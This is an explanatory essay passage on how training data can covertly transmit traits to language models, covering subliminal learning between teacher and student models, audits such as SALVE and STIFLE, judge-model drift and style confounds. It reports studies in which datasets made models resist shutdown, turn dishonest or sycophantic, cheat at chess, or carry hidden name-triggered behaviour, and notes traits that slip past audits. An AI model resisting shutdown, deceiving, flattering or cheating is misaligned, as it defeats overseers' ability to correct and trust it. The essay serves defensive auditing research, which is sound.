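Reading the data predicts such effects much less reliably. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each that changed a model's behavior in ways their contents didn't suggest, such as making it resist shutdown. On a varied set of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

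This is a reason to ask a judge model what an entire dataset would teach, as well as whether each example is acceptable. But the researchers searched for surprising datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how common such datasets are. The researchers do cite one case from practice. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest.

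Even the best reader can't find a trait in text that shows no sign of it. Liu and colleagues found that political leanings could pass from one model to another through answers to math problems.

### When the judge changes

A change in the judge can be larger than the drift the judge is supposed to measure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than its predecessor, which is six times the shift in the example above. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

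Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each failure. If all scores move by about the same amount, the developer can adjust for the shift. If the ranking changes, the developer has to score the old examples again. If nearly all the scores become the same, the new judge is unusable for that task. They found that about 200 test calls were enough to tell these failures apart.

Correcting for a change of judge takes many more examples when the drift is small. If the old and new judges' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between their scores for the same example has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.63$. With 200 examples, the standard error of the average difference is 0.045, almost as large as the drift of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 4,000 examples.

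Drift is harder to detect when the judge changes along with the data. If a company uses the same source to update both the model that writes its answers and the model that judges them, both may become more deferential. The judge could then treat the new answers as normal, and the chart would stay flat.

Re-scoring examples with fixed human labels can reveal whether the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) regularly gave a judge such examples to score again. A betting monitor, like the one used for clinic notes, tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Because the examples and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can widen the gap. The method detected a new judge version in all 60 test runs. By contrast, a conventional test repeated after every new score gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

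The judge has to score the fixed examples often enough for its own drift to be detected before that drift sets off the main alarm. In another test, Li made the judge's instructions stricter, which lowered the scores of the product being monitored. The method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

These checks are still necessary with a stronger judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges were less influenced by an answer's length or its position in a pair, but still showed some bias.

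### Style that looks like values

A score meant to measure values may partly measure style. Suppose answers that begin by thanking the user score half a standard deviation higher for deference than answers that give the same advice without the thanks. If such answers rise from 20% to 30% of the corpus, the average score rises by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ standard deviations. This increase would look exactly like the drift in the worked example.

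Preference data contain many such effects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyzed seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adjusting for answer length. On Arena, the model-comparison website, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. A developer who charted only which answers won could easily confuse a change in formatting with a change in attitudes to refusal.

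Separating the two is difficult even inside a model. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning a single formatting habit, such as bold text or emoji. Most of their methods also reduced the other habits, because they acted on style more generally.

The rewriting test described for filters also works here. If changing only the style of an answer changes its score, the score partly reflects style. Changing the advice while keeping the style checks for the opposite problem, where the score stays the same even though the values have changed.

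### No neutral baseline

A reference set can show whether values have changed, but not which values are right. The preferences recorded in existing datasets conflict. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while the people who rated answers for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked them. The HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests, while Arena users tended to vote against refusals.

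An even split between two groups isn't neutral. Liu and colleagues treat equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans as balance, which is reasonable for their experiment but ignores everyone else, as well as members of each party who disagree with its majority. On a question of fact, giving both groups equal weight could also mean giving a wrong answer half the time.

The share of neutral answers is no better a standard, because an assistant could reach 100% by refusing every question. Developers must therefore decide which values they want and how much change they will accept. They may also decide that the reference data were wrong. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on Arena examples that rewarded harmful answers over refusals, which raised a safety score by 37% without reducing general performance. A monitor comparing the corrected data with the original would have raised an alarm.

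## Number lists from a biased model: a trait no reader can find

A model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers, which express no values for a developer to judge. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it continue number sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favorite animal, this copy was much more likely to name the owl than before the training.

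In this kind of experiment, the biased model is the teacher and the model trained on its output is the student. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect for other animals and for trees. They also found it when the training data was computer code or written mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned teachers also produced misaligned students. The headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, comes from one such student's answer.

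### Ruling out simpler explanations

Cloud and colleagues kept only responses that matched a strict number format, which would exclude any mention of owls. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23% to 38% of the responses and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. For misaligned teachers, Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When the data were mathematical reasoning, they kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked well-behaved.

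As a control, they trained another student on numbers the same model generated without the owl instruction. This showed how training on numbers alone affects a student's preferences.

The researchers also looked for the trait in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the pattern without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

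van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In one case, Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him. But the effect sometimes ran backward. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

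They also compared 30,000 number sequences from a teacher biased toward pandas with sequences from an unbiased one. Both teachers overused numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, by about the same amount. A simple classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart had an AUC of 0.53. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random sequence from the biased teacher above a random one from the unbiased teacher, so guessing gives 0.5.

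That classifier is useless for judging single sequences, but an AUC of 0.53 can still be evidence that the datasets differ. On a test set of 3,000 sequences of each kind, chance would produce an AUC that high less than once in 10,000 tests. A two-sample test could therefore detect the difference, but it wouldn't reveal that the trait involves pandas.

A blacklist of suspicious numbers wouldn't help much either. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated random numbers without a teacher, estimated how each one would affect a model's liking for an animal, and left some out of the training signal. This changed the model's favorite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed.

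### Why the starting point matters

The teacher and student usually have to start from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, widens the condition to include "behaviourally matched" base models. Later experiments found some transfer between unrelated models when the training prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

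A toy model with two weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose $a$ controls the model's preference for owls, and the model's tendency to write a certain number is $2a + b$. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which raises its tendency to write that number by 0.2.

The student trains to match that rise of 0.2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, so $a$ moves twice as far as $b$. The student matches the teacher when $a$ has risen by 0.08 and $b$ by 0.04. Its preference for owls also rises, although it trained only on the number. In a different model, the number tendency might be $b - a$. Matching the same rise of 0.2 would then lower $a$ by 0.1 and weaken the student's preference for owls.

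For a real network, let $\Delta$ be the change that made the teacher biased, and let $J$ describe how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first small step is roughly proportional to $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. Its component in the teacher's direction has the sign of

$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

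A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step. The result doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, and it applies to teachers whose weights have changed, whereas in many of the experiments the teacher only had a prompt.

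The effect also appeared in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the student learned to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognize digits far better than chance, without having trained on any images of digits.

### Three accounts of what the student learns

Researchers disagree about how this works in language models. An early theory was that some numbers are tied to some animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. In later experiments, the effect persisted without such pairs. Most of the signal came from a few positions in the data where teachers with different biases would have written different digits.

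In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, which, like a persona vector, changes behavior when added to the model's activations. They found that the teacher's prompt shifted its activations and that training shifted the student's in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

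This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen's students generally learned to prefer the ones whose vector worked when added directly to Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did nothing, and neither did training on the corresponding numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether meaningful associations carry the trait. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because cats proverbially have nine lives. If so, adding random noise to the weights should drown out such associations and weaken the effect. Instead, the effect was 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama when the same noisy model served as teacher and student, so accidental connections inside the model seem to carry much of the signal.

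Hadley and Gultepe agree that students imitate a steering vector when the teacher's bias came from one. But they found no imitation when the bias came from a prompt, which Blank and colleagues mainly studied. Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests to describe each animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the animal-loving prompt itself caused. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teachers' numbers. The two groups also mostly used different models.

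Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) link the effect to the training method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves, Qwen named wolves in up to 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. Before this training, the rate was 9%.

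Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA, but they treat LoRA as part of the mechanism rather than calling the effect an artifact. "Artifact" seems too strong as a general description, since the digit experiment produced the effect in a small network without LoRA. The finding still suggests that a developer who retrains all of a model's weights may face less risk. How the effect arose in OpenAI's models remains unclear, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

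### Recovering the teacher's prompt

The student can acquire the trait, so the dataset must contain information about it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method meant to put this information into words. It searches for the system prompt under which the original model best predicts the whole dataset.

Suppose the teacher wrote its responses $y$ under the prompt $s^*$. For any other prompt $s$, the expected loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data, is

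$$L(s) = H + D\big(p(y \mid s^*)\,\Vert\, p(y \mid s)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's responses, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if $s$ gives the same distribution of responses as the true prompt. With enough data, no prompt should predict the responses better than the one that generated them, even if the responses contain only numbers.

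Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE narrows the search in three steps:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of numbers, each the size of a token's embedding, and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset well. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which often turns these numbers into readable sentences.
3. It builds a prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it tries 64 continuations, measures the loss of each on 256 examples from the dataset, and keeps the best four.

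In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues used Qwen to make four datasets, one each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls, and ran each method five times on each dataset. The table shows the average loss on new examples from the same teacher, and how often the model named the right animal when given each prompt.

| System prompt | Loss | Answers naming the animal | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
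| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Found by LARGO, an earlier method | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA, which searches over tokens | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini after seeing examples | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

For the cat data, SALVE's best prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini received examples from the dataset and the scores of its earlier attempts, but wrote prompts about solving number puzzles.

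The developer needs a prompt that both has a low loss on the data and makes sense. GBDA's prompts predicted the numbers nearly as well as SALVE's, but they were gibberish and hardly changed the model's favorite animal.

### Why the whole dataset helps

SALVE compares prompts by adding up evidence across responses, as the likelihood ratios did for jokes. If mentioning cats in a prompt lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per token, a 40-token response provides only 0.04 nats of evidence, but 256 such responses together provide 10.2 nats on average, or odds of about 28,000 to 1.

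The true prompt was much easier to tell from the default one. If the losses in the table are averages per token, as is usual, the gap of 0.106 adds up to about 4 nats over a 40-token response. Someone who already had both prompts could choose between them after a few responses. Human readers fail mainly because they don't know what the model would have written under each prompt. The preference for cats may account for only part of the gap, which includes every effect of the teacher's prompt on its numbers.

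The test can find a trait even when training doesn't pass it on. Llama students hardly changed under the usual training method, but SALVE still recovered the animal from their teachers' numbers. When Hu and colleagues then added 16 meaningless tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, the preference appeared. Training only the model's embeddings, which represent the input tokens, also worked. Hadley and Gultepe had already found a strong effect in one of these Llama models, using three times as many examples and different training settings. So the failure with Ministral doesn't show that the model is immune.

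### Diluted data and steered teachers

Real datasets come from many sources, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of each dataset with numbers from an unbiased model or a random-number generator. As the biased share grew, SALVE began to name the animal at about the point where students began to prefer it. The exception was the eagle data, where the student often gave its own name, Qwen, as its favorite animal.

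This is a useful result, because a warning matters most when the data would change a model. But SALVE can't find a small biased portion simply by using more data, since one prompt has to predict the whole mixture. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ is biased, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mix}}(s) = \varepsilon L_{\text{biased}}(s) + (1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}}(s)$$

Suppose a cat prompt lowers the loss by 0.1 on biased examples and raises it by 0.1 on clean ones, compared with the default prompt. Its average loss is then lower than the default's only if more than half of the examples are biased, however large the dataset is. A milder prompt could have a lower average loss than the default even with a smaller share of biased examples. If the developer has recorded which model wrote each example, testing each source separately avoids much of this problem.

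SALVE was much less reliable when a steering vector, rather than a prompt, had biased the teacher. In about a third of those runs, SALVE's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected a different one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more generic prompt may have fitted the data better. A short text also can't express every change to a model's activations. Hadley and Gultepe found a possible alternative for steered teachers. They calculated how training on the numbers would shift the original model's activations, and the average shift pointed partly along the teacher's steering vector. The model's ordinary activations on the same numbers showed no such alignment.

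SALVE also worked on some subsets of real preference data that researchers had selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. On random subsets, it almost always returned generic prompts. But some of the recovered prompts contained invented details. For example, one prompt about flattery included a digression about carbohydrates. Researchers deliberately constructed all the biased datasets in these experiments, so the results don't show how often SALVE would find a real problem or raise a false alarm in ordinary training data.

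### Looking for what several datasets share

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method for developers who have several datasets from the same teacher model. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. A bias in the teacher should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while the changes from learning to code, do arithmetic or summarize news should differ between copies.

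If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose the datasets move the model an average of 1 unit toward owls (standard deviation 0.1) and 5 units toward better arithmetic (standard deviation 2). The average change is mostly toward better arithmetic. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for owls and 1.25 for arithmetic, so the result points almost entirely toward owls.

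Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including lists of colors, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from a model trained on the tenth. When they subtracted a suitable amount, the preference disappeared and the model still performed well on the task. To find out what the direction meant, they made a change several times larger along the same line, and the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as those about capital cities.

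STIFLE doesn't need a prompt that describes the trait, but it requires many training runs, whereas SALVE needs one dataset and no student. STIFLE also always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. A harmless habit that appears in all the datasets, such as a style of punctuation, could look just as consistent as a bias. The tests used only Qwen and animal preferences, with the same instruction to the teacher in every task.

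### What an audit can miss

Madl (2026) argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that no single audit will work for every hidden trait, because traits can reach the student in different ways. Madl tested a measure called coverage, which can predict a dataset's effect before the student trains on it. Coverage compares the direction of the student's first update with the direction the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired the trait. In small digit-recognition networks, it ranked the datasets by their effect almost perfectly (correlation of about 0.95).

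In language models, it wasn't a reliable warning. Madl trained students to match a teacher's word probabilities but left out a name, such as a company's, from the training signal. The students' probability of using the omitted name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because the probabilities of related tokens carried the preference. This kind of trait is fairly easy to detect after training by looking for words that have become unusually likely.

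Sycophancy was harder to catch. Madl left out the words that expressed agreement or correction, and the students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree. Four audits missed it in two families of models. This training data was more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are, because it included situations that called for the student to agree or disagree. Still, the result shows that data can pass an audit and transmit a trait anyway. Madl's work came before SALVE and STIFLE, so it doesn't show whether either would have caught this case.

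Auditing each dataset separately can also fail because datasets interact. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden behavior once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. Developers should therefore test the final mixture as well as its parts.

Developers can also look for a trait in the trained model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights, including traits that didn't show up in generated images. The *Nature* paper recommends also checking where models and their training data came from. If a developer knows which model wrote a dataset, using the dataset to train a model from an unrelated family should reduce the risk, though not remove it.

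### Simple traits and a constant bias

Most of these experiments used simple, harmless preferences, such as a favorite animal, but more complicated behavior can also transfer, at least partly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A second teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A third teacher cheated at chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some of these experiments gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text a developer would normally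 collect.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a student picks up one trait, related traits often become more likely too. A test that counts only mentions of owls could therefore miss part of the change.

The teacher's bias in these experiments also stayed constant, whereas a drifting corpus changes slowly. Vo and colleagues came closest to testing drift when they trained ten generations of Qwen models, each on numbers from the one before. The trait faded over the generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, the next generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The researchers picked two of their three teachers partly because most of those models' output passed the number filter, so these rates may not be typical.

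The faded trait was easy to overlook. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted toward the original teacher's.

If a teacher's bias grew slowly, a developer could combine SALVE with a control chart. Once SALVE had suggested a prompt, the developer could plot how much better that prompt predicts each new batch than the default prompt does. Finding the prompt would be the hard part, because the early batches would contain too little of the bias for SALVE to identify it.
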